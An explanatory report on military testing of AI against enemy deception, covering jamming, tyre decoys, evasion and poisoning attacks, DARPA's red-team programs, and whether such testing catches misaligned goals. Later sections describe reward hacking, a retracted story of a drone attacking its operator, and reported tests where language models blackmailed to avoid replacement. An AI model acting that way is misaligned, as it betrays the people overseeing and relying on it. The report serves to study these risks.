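# Does military demand for adversarially robust AI extend to detecting misaligned goals?

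## Why armed forces test AI for enemy deception

Armed forces use AI to find targets in images, sort intelligence, plan operations and support attacks on computer networks. An opponent has good reason to make each of these systems fail, so defence ministries test AI against deliberate deception as well as ordinary faults. Some have begun to pay specialists to attack their own side's systems before an enemy does. Armies were fooling each other's sensors long before machine learning, and much of what AI testers worry about is an extension of that practice.

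### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

Russian forces jammed Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell, by drowning out the GPS signals that steer it. When the signals get through, the shell can land within about 4 metres of its target. Ukrainian researchers compiled data on nearly 3,000 of these shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Kyiv Post reported that 55 percent hit their targets in January 2023 and 6 percent in August, though the August figure is rough because the data for the later months were incomplete. Because the hit rate had fallen, the Ukrainian military stopped using the shells, according to two artillery commanders cited by The Japan Times (2024).

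In spoofing, the opponent sends a false signal instead of blocking the true one. A GPS receiver calculates its position from time stamps that satellites broadcast, so false time stamps give it a false position. In the same account of Western weapons in Ukraine, Kyiv Post described weapons that calculated their course from false data and drifted away from the target. The hit rates do not show how many shells Russian forces jammed and how many they spoofed.

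Decoys can mislead weapons that use sensors to find their targets. At Engels-2, a bomber base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, Russian forces painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac beside the real aircraft. The likely purpose, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), was to lure away missiles that steer by comparing sensor images with stored ones. Elsewhere, Russian forces painted a decoy submarine at a naval base and added a fake sail.

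From the autumn of 2023, ground crews at Engels-2 also laid car tyres over the wings and fuselages of the real bombers. Some observers took the tyres for improvised armour against drones. But Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer vision models (programs that recognise objects in images) have trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies event *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). The War Zone took her remark as confirmation that the Russians were trying to confuse such models. The remark is better evidence about the software than about Russian motives, and she gave no figures.

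A bomber covered in tyres is an adversarial input, meaning an input that an opponent makes to cause a wrong output. The term also covers an image with a few altered pixels and an instruction hidden in a document for a language model to read. Like the painted silhouette, an adversarial input requires no access to the weapon itself, and the opponent can change it overnight. Moore worried that if adjusting a model to the tyres took six months, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day.

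### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Most modern vision software is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network to find bombers in satellite photographs, engineers collect many photographs and mark the ones that contain bombers. The parameters start out arbitrary, so the network's first answers are too. For each photograph, a training program compares the network's answer with the mark, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the answer less wrong, and shifts the parameter in that direction. After many of these small corrections, the network answers correctly for most of the training photographs, and usually for new ones that resemble them.

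Nobody writes a rule about wings or engines, which is why tyres can matter so much. If no photograph in the training set showed a bomber under tyres, training never adjusted the parameters towards calling that shape a bomber. Moore's remedy follows from this, and is that soldiers who spot the new disguise should be able to label pictures of it and send them back for retraining.

To find out what conventional software will do in some situation, an engineer can trace the rules that a programmer wrote. A trained network consists of a fairly short program for doing arithmetic and an enormous table of numbers, called parameters. A network that finds bombers and one that finds buses might use the same arithmetic and differ only in their parameters, and nobody can simply read rules off those numbers. The largest systems have as many as trillions of parameters, according to *Off Target* (2026), a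 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper judges it prohibitively difficult to predict reliably how a sufficiently large and complex network will react across varied scenarios.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in much the same way, but to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They then train the models further, and CNAS reports that since late 2024 a growing share of progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as solving mathematical problems and strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

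### Testing and red teams

Nobody can predict a network's future behaviour from its parameters, so a buyer has to try it out. Defence ministries have a formal process for this, called test and evaluation, with two broad stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical specifications while they can still change the design, often in a laboratory or on a proving ground. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, so that commanders learn whether a unit can fight with it. A radar may meet every specification in the first stage and perform poorly in the second, because its screens confuse tired operators or because it works badly alongside other radars.

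In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan compare evaluating military AI to flight-testing a fighter jet, and find that the US Department of Defense falls far short of that standard. The department's digital and AI office has published test guidelines, but no one maintains a collection of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for military work. The yearly number of benchmarking studies on language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent of such studies concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

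The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attacks on an organisation's security. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adopts that definition for SABER, a program through which the Pentagon's research agency wants to build a red team for battlefield AI. The team would carry out attacks, show the damage, and find out which defences help. Ordinary testers might score a bomber-spotting network on a thousand new photographs of airfields. A red team tries the attacks it thinks an enemy could mount, so it would put tyres on the bombers to see whether the network still recognised them.

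### The Patriot failures

Many weapons fail without enemy interference. Two standard examples involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and in both the relevant software consisted of rules that people had written.

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Auditors working for Congress set out the cause in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Once the radar had detected a Scud, the computer calculated the patch of sky in which to look for it next, using the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To use the count in the calculation, the computer had to convert it into a different kind of number, and its 24-bit registers made the conversion slightly inexact. The longer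 the system ran, the larger the count and the larger the error:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place altogether. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

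The Army already knew of a problem from Israeli data, received on 11 February, that showed a shift after 8 hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for such periods. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day late, and an endurance test followed. GAO's staff could verify the diagnosis by reading the relevant programs and machine instructions, and they checked the repair by redoing the key calculations, but nobody can check a neural network's parameters in that way.

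The 2003 failures had more complicated causes. On 22 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found several causes. Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment did not answer the battery's query, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, this crew had about one minute to decide, but Army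 researcher John Hawley puts the time at under ten seconds.

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in that war. Two hit friendly aircraft and the other nine stopped enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success and attributed the friendly fire partly to the number of coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone.

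The military again looked for fixes. The RAF's commander called for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, and the Army rewrote software and tried out a new command post. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully dealt with the problem and training did not cover it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, and no test checked whether they would. Hawley also reports that when troops tried out the new software, the same kind of friendly fire was still too frequent.

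### Dependability as fighting strength

A weapon that fails in combat is useless, or worse, so armed forces have their own reason to demand dependable AI, even without pressure from regulators or ethicists. Ukraine's abandonment of its jammed weapons fits this argument well. CNAS makes the same point about the contest between the United States and its rivals, and expects the decisive advantage to go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

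An army that wants reliable weapons has a motive to look for faults, but it may look in the wrong place, or find a fault and leave it unfixed. The US Army wanted its Patriot missile system to be dependable and, having no ready substitute, kept it and repaired it. Yet for years the Army neglected a fault that its own tests had exposed.

Training can also leave a system with a misaligned goal, an aim that differs from what its developers or operators intend, and such a system could fail its users with no enemy present. The pressure that makes armed forces test for enemy deception may or may not lead them to look for such goals. Forces that need systems they can trust, and already pay people to break them, might go on to examine what those systems have learned to pursue. Or they might test only inputs, because red teams imitate enemies and a goal that no enemy planted is not an attack.

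## Adversarial robustness and what military red teams attack

A network's adversarial robustness is how often it gives the right output when an opponent may alter its inputs within stated limits. Suppose network A labels 95 of 100 airfield photographs correctly, but only 10 after an opponent has altered every photograph as damagingly as the limits allow. Network B labels 85 correctly, and 60 after the alterations. A does better in an ordinary test, but B is more robust. DARPA first paid researchers to make networks more robust, and now pays for a red team to find out how badly an enemy could disrupt real vehicles and drones.

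### The robustness formula

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a network's parameters to make its average error small. Engineers who want robustness make the average error small on inputs that have already undergone the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, y is the right answer for it, such as "bomber", and θ stands for the network's parameters. An opponent alters the input by adding a change δ, which must come from S, the set of allowed changes. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The innermost operation, the max, gives the largest loss that an allowed change can cause. The 𝔼 averages those worst cases over examples drawn from D, the range of situations that the network has to handle. The min means choosing the parameters that make this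 average as small as possible.

In adversarial training, a program searches for the allowed change to each photograph that does the most harm, then adjusts the network's parameters so that it answers the altered photograph correctly. In its 2019 call for proposals for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, its first program on the subject, DARPA judged the method slow but promising, because it should work against any attack that makes only the allowed kind of change.

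Adversarial training starts with a choice of S, the set of changes the opponent may make. One common choice lets the opponent alter every pixel, but none by more than 8 steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. A network that withstands all such changes may still miss a bomber covered in tyres, because tyres change some pixels by far more than 8 steps. DARPA made the same criticism in 2019, saying that adversarial training protects only against changes measured in one predetermined way and that other kinds of attack still get through. Nobody has a complete list of what an enemy might do to an airfield, so a claim of robustness covers only the changes included in S.

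The formula also requires y, the correct answer. An analyst can easily find it for a photograph of a bomber by checking what was on the tarmac. But when software recommends which of two bridges to attack, staff officers may disagree about the right answer, and without an agreed answer nobody can calculate the loss. Even where y is clear, the loss measures only how well the network's answers match y on the examples in D, not what the network learned in order to produce them.

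### Threat models and types of attack

S is one part of a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they can change, what they want and how much they know. In the GARD call, DARPA separated white-box attackers, who have the network and all its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. Blind attackers have no access to the model, so they develop an attack on another model and hope that it transfers. DARPA thought that researchers had neglected blind attacks, which matter because keeping a model secret does not defend against them. The Russian crews who put tyres on bombers were presumably working blind, or close to it.

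In an evasion attack, the opponent alters the input to a finished system. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described two forms at a public event (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). An opponent can add a pattern of noise to sensor data, or can design a sticker that makes the software overlook a physical object or mistake a tank for a school bus. The standard civilian example, which DARPA (2019) used when it launched GARD, is a stop sign with small visual alterations. Any driver could still read the sign, but a self-driving car's software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

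In a poisoning attack, the opponent corrupts the data from which a system learns. DARPA gives an example in its call for proposals for SABER, its current red-team program. An intruder gets into the store of data used to retrain a vehicle's vision software. After retraining, the vehicle performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges, so ordinary test and evaluation would pass it. Moore's plan to retrain models on soldiers' own pictures would give such an intruder an opening. An opponent can also use poisoning to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. US agencies have funded separate research on detecting backdoors.

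Model theft means copying a system, either by stealing its parameters or by training an imitation on its answers to many questions. The thief can then rehearse evasion attacks in private. In an inference attack, an opponent works out from a model's behaviour what was in its training data, which might reveal what an army has photographed. The open-source toolbox that GARD adopted covers evasion, poisoning, theft and inference, according to DARPA (2021).

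Prompt injection is specific to language models. These models receive their user's instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, so they may follow an instruction that an opponent plants in a document. Schulman (2025), in *The next innovation in AI for defense*, names prompt injection among the risks of the US Army and Air Force's rapid adoption of language models. He works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, and he gives no military example. The robustness formula fits prompt injection poorly because S would have to contain almost any text an opponent could write.

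### GARD, 2019 to 2024

When DARPA called for GARD proposals in February 2019, researchers were mostly devising defences against one attack at a time, and attackers kept finding ways round them. DARPA described the field as increasingly pessimistic, and some theoretical work suggested that attacks on standard neural networks were unavoidable. The agency therefore refused to pay for defences against single attacks. It wanted a theory of why networks are vulnerable, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to compare defences.

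The program was to last 48 months, in three phases. Every team building defences had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. DARPA barred teams from inventing new attacks, so they could test themselves only against published ones, including any that appeared while the program was running. This made the results easier to compare, but it also meant that no defence was tested against an opponent who kept a new method secret, as a real enemy would.

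GARD left behind mostly software and data, which DARPA's *GARD* lists. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can run repeatable trials of a defence. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, mentioned above, began outside the program, and GARD's researchers developed it further. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world, and Google contributed practice examples of common ideas for defences. Turek told the 2024 event that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against stickers and noise and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, but he was judging his own agency's program and gave no figures in support. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon asked for $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA's *SABER*, which summarizes the successor program, states that the security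 risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown".

The GARD call defines the program's subject as attacks that "induce incorrect behavior in ML systems by manipulating their inputs". Bruce Draper, who managed GARD near its end, similarly told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, that the attacker's purpose is to fool a system into behaving incorrectly. Neither description covers a system that learned a wrong aim in training, unless someone had manipulated it. DARPA also wanted systems to withstand the disturbances of normal operation, but those disturbances still affect the input, and a system can have a wrong aim even when every input is clean.

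### SABER: attacking real vehicles and drones

By the time GARD was ending, the Pentagon had begun red-teaming whole machines. In late 2023 American, British and Australian teams took robotic ground vehicles to a training area in South Australia, where Australian scientists simulated attacks on their communications, optical sensors and navigation. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, called this "rigorous red teaming" (Cooper 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*).

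DARPA's SABER program is an attempt to turn such trials into a method. DARPA set out the plan in March 2025 in its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). It objected that academics in earlier research had usually given themselves full access to a model and complete control over its input. On a battlefield, an attacker has to get hold of the model somehow, and a sticker has to work in bad light, in rain, and from whatever angle the sensor approaches. Nobody had shown that the published attacks worked under such conditions, so the danger might be smaller than the laboratory results suggested. It might also be larger, since an enemy could combine methods that researchers had studied separately.

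The program's manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, put its hypothesis to prospective bidders. According to Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a red team that combines four families of technique can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. DARPA abbreviates the four as PACE:

- Physical techniques change the surroundings, for example with printed patches.
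- Adversarial AI techniques calculate which change to an input will do the most damage to a model.
- Cyber techniques get into the computers that store the data or the model.
- Electronic warfare disturbs sensors or signals by radio and other emissions.

A team might break into a computer to copy a model's parameters, use the copy to design an adversarial patch, and then put the patch where a vehicle will pass. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain.

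Bastian favors combining techniques because an enemy can reach a system at many points besides the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he listed the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data, the communication links, and the model itself, both in development and in use. Contractors develop attack tools, existing research teams supply the machines, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. The attackers start without passwords or model parameters, though DARPA says in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will also try out several levels of access, from full knowledge to none.

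DARPA planned two exercises of nine months each:

| | Ground vehicle | Helicopter-type drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar (laser ranging), radar | Cameras, thermal imaging |
| The machine's task | Drive itself across terrain to a set point | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to do | Reduce average speed | Reduce the rate of successful missions |
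| Place in the 24-month plan | Months 5 to 13 | Months 14 to 22 |

One prospective bidder referred to the ground vehicle as RACER, and DARPA's answer did not correct the name. RACER is another DARPA program, which built software that drives vehicles off-road without GPS or a planned route (Daigle, 2026, *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint*). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which four RACER vehicles moved and detected simulated targets by themselves, while a human had to approve any shot. If SABER does use these vehicles, its red team will be attacking the movement and target detection that they do without a human.

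Each exercise contains four experiments of about a week. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, and its result becomes the baseline. In later experiments it uses the contractors' new tools and tries to beat the baseline by 10, 20 and finally 40 percent on this score:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each rescaled to lie between zero and one. The θ's are weights that add up to one and express how much each quantity matters, not a network's parameters. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 10 km/h under attack, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, the denominator is 0.4 and the score is 2.5. If a better patch slows the vehicle to 5 km/h with the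 same T and C, P falls to 0.25 and the score rises to about 3.2, a gain of 26 percent. The red team could also raise its score by doing the same damage faster or more cheaply.

A finding in SABER must be an "AI attack effect", which DARPA defines as "an impact by an adversary's attack on an AI-enabled system" that lets the adversary manipulate the system's output. This excludes even some attacks. Breaking into a vehicle's computer to alter its model so that it steers wrongly is in scope, but taking over the steering directly, without touching the AI, is not.

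A wrong goal with no attacker present would not count, and it would not show up in the score because P is a ratio. Suppose a vehicle lost points in training whenever it got stuck, and learned to avoid soft ground altogether, even when that meant long detours. It might average 10 km/h when nobody was attacking it. If a patch did not slow it further, P would be 1, the same score as for a fast, well-behaved vehicle that had resisted the patch, because the baseline speed would already reflect the fault. A red team could still stumble on the aversion and exploit it by making firm ground look soft. The team would then record a successful attack on the vehicle's perception, when much of the trouble lay in what the vehicle had learned to avoid.

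The engineers who supply the vehicle could notice its poor baseline speed and investigate, but SABER doesn't pay them to. DARPA told bidders that the program "is not interested in defense", although the red team will share what it learns with the suppliers. DARPA's definitions may also spread beyond the program, because the agency intends to pass the results to the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command, among others. If testers there adopt the score along with the tools, they will be using a measure that doesn't count faults that no enemy has caused.

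The first contracts came in February 2026. BAE Systems won one for $3.9 million early in the month and Lockheed Martin won one for $4.7 million later, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks. The three contracts total $12.6 million, a small sum by the standards of military research. DARPA received 51 bids, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. HigherGov also lists the term of BAE's contract as February 2026 to January 2028. If the 24-month plan runs from the same date, the ground-vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, and the drone exercise will follow. No results appear to be public yet, and many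 may never be, because participants need a security clearance and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish.

### Crowdsourced tests of language models

SABER covers only discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by classifying an object or judging whether a slope is passable. DARPA said, in answer to a question, that language models were out of scope. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

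The Pentagon's digital and AI office has crowdsourced tests of language models. In 2024 it offered the public money for finding biased output from a chatbot. In January 2025 it announced the results of a larger pilot on military medicine, run with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that stages public tests of AI. More than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts from the armed forces and defence health bodies tested three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the participants held, and many reports may describe the same flaw.

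Participants in the medical pilot could report faults that involved no attacker, such as bias, which a model can pick up from its training data without anyone intending it. If a chatbot had learned to take some patients' pain less seriously than others', that would have been a valid finding. Of the three efforts, this one comes closest to catching a misaligned goal. But a participant would have reported a bad answer, which could come from a gap in the model's medical knowledge, a clumsy question or a goal the model had learned, and someone would have to investigate further to tell which. A chatbot with a misaligned goal that gave good answers during the pilot would have produced no finding.

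## Misaligned goals and why robustness to inputs does not rule them out

Suppose a military chatbot tells a medic to give twice the safe dose of a drug. It may never have learned the right dose, or an enemy may have tampered with its training data. Or the medic may have suggested the wrong dose first, and the chatbot may have learned to agree with users because the people who rated its answers in training liked agreement. Only in the third case does the chatbot have a misaligned goal. The medic gets the same answer in all three cases, but each cause needs a different repair.

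### Wrong goals, weak skills and enemy tampering

CNAS separates a misaligned system from an unskilled one by what happens when the system becomes more capable. A sharper camera helps a targeting program that misses vehicles in fog, but it also helps a program that has learned to target the wrong things find more of them. CNAS adds that errors from a wrong goal tend to accumulate. An imperfect supply-planning program wastes some fuel, but its later decisions can make up for earlier ones. A misaligned one keeps erring in the same direction and may work against attempts to correct it.

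An enemy who tampers with a model chooses what it will do, whereas a misaligned goal can emerge from ordinary training on clean data. The two problems can look alike from outside, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools apply to both. But guarding the training data against intruders does not prevent misaligned goals that arise without tampering.

Software can have a goal without having wishes, in the sense that it appears from its behaviour to maximise some reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls that reward the "behavioral objective" and the reward on which developers trained the system the "intended objective". The developers know the intended objective because they wrote it down, but they have to infer the behavioral one by watching the system in varied situations.

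### Specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, a system learns what its developers want only through a score. If the score leaves something out, the system may find a way to score well without doing the job, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Models that write code can similarly learn to pass automated checks through a loophole without writing a correct program.

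The best-known military example of specification gaming is a simulated test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The Society's account of his talk, quoted in Willison (2023), described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. In that account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it treated the human's refusals as interference and "attacked the operator in the simulation". Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported that the test had taken place.

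Hamilton then told the Society's magazine that he "misspoke", according to Aviacionline. The Society corrected its account, and Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces part of the correction. Hamilton called the story a thought experiment from outside the military and said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The press was reporting the retraction by 3 June, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023).

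The thought experiment is coherent. If a drone earns points only for destroying missile sites and loses none for attacking its own side, it can raise its score by removing an operator who keeps refusing permission. Hamilton thought this outcome plausible, and his opinion carries some weight because he was responsible for testing such systems, but the story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves.

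### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

A system can also learn the wrong goal when it is scored correctly. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) to measure how trained players perform on unfamiliar levels. The player starts at the far left and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right, which is its only reward. A level ends when the player gets the coin, dies or has used 1,000 time steps.

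Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

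The researchers made the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always stood, permeable to check whether the network was heading for the wall or just heading right. All 114 times the network reached the wall, it carried on through, so "go right" was the better description. A second network, the critic, estimated during training how much reward each situation would lead to. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. One training run had produced two different stand-ins for the coin, and an engineer who examined only the critic would have predicted the first network's behaviour wrongly.

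In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how much the coin influenced the network's behaviour. On 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, the trained network got it 59.13 percent of the time. A simple program that kept moving right, jumping or dropping at random, got it 55.50 percent of the time by bumping into it. The trained network's skill at staying alive could account for the entire difference of 3.63 percentage points.

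Armstrong and colleagues also give a compact definition, adapted from Langosco and colleagues:

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ on } E, \qquad\qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ on } E'$$

Here π is the trained system's behaviour, and E is the set of situations it met in training. R is the intended reward, R′ is some other reward, and π^R and π^R′ are the behaviours that would earn the most of each. In training, these two behaviours coincide, so the system's behaviour matches both. In the new situations E′ they differ, and the system follows π^R′. In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. Testing on E cannot distinguish R from R′, however large E is, so the 100,000 training levels did not help.

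In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got similar results when they spread the coin over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and their network then found coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly for a company that owns a proprietary method, raised the success rate to 71.70 percent with a program that worked out two candidate rewards, from which a human chose the right one. That is a clear improvement, but their subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, since the player still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

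All these remedies depended on someone knowing, or the program detecting, that the coin's position mattered. That is obvious afterwards in a game with one coin, but Langosco and colleagues found less obvious cases. They trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour, although its training had not distinguished colour from shape. In another game, the player earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A supply-planning system that had learned to value stockpiles because stocks were always short in training might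 make the same mistake.

### Does an image classifier have a goal?

AI researchers have long told a story, possibly a legend, about a network trained to tell photographs of tanks from photographs of empty forest. The photographers had taken the two sets in different weather, and the network learned to recognise the weather instead. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as the same problem as CoinRun, with the weather as a "proxy goal".

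There is a good case for agreeing with them. Sunshine coincided with tanks during training but not afterwards, and the same was true of the right-hand end and the coin. The network also counts as misaligned under CNAS's test, because a better camera would only make it better at judging the weather.

But CoinRun's player showed its skill by getting past the obstacles and, separately, its aim by where it went. A classifier produces one label per picture, and nobody can tell from the labels whether it could recognise tanks but was using something else, or simply could not recognise tanks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in such systems, which is partly why they chose to study players.

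They also proposed a way to measure the difference. Take the path that a system follows and ask which of two explanations makes it more probable. Either the system is an agent heading for some goal, or it is a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little reward in new conditions and the agent explanation fits its path better. The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower number means a better fit:

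| What the path does | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes efficiently to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders, having lost the route it memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The measure distinguished a capable walker with the wrong destination from one that was lost. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so nobody could run it on a combat drone. It still helps with the tank network. By this measure, the network is a device with a misleading cue, because a fixed rule that turns weather into labels accounts for everything it does, and it follows no path that a goal could explain.

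The term "misaligned goal" is more useful if kept for systems that choose a series of actions. If it also covered a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, any defence tester who photographs tanks in new weather would already be looking for misaligned goals. The boundary is still not sharp, because someone could install the tank network in a drone that picks its own targets. The drone would then have a misaligned goal, since it would fly competently towards sunny patches of forest.

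### Evidence from language models

CoinRun's player was a small network with one simple task. Large language models learn from much of what people have written, including a great deal about lying and getting one's way. Armed forces are now adopting these models. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. According to LawAI, each model acted as an email agent for a fictional company and had a harmless goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read in the company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair.

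Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

These tests are imperfect evidence of misaligned goals in the sense defined above. The researchers had written a goal into each model's instructions, so a model that blackmailed someone to keep pursuing it was using terrible means to achieve a goal it had been given. But models also turned to harmful acts when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, and nobody had told them to preserve themselves. Anthropic now attributes such behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to the news report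 *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*. If so, the models learned the behaviour in training without their developers intending it. CNAS worries that the familiar story of a military AI turning on its operators could affect models in defence use in the same way. The rogue drone story is now part of the text from which models learn.

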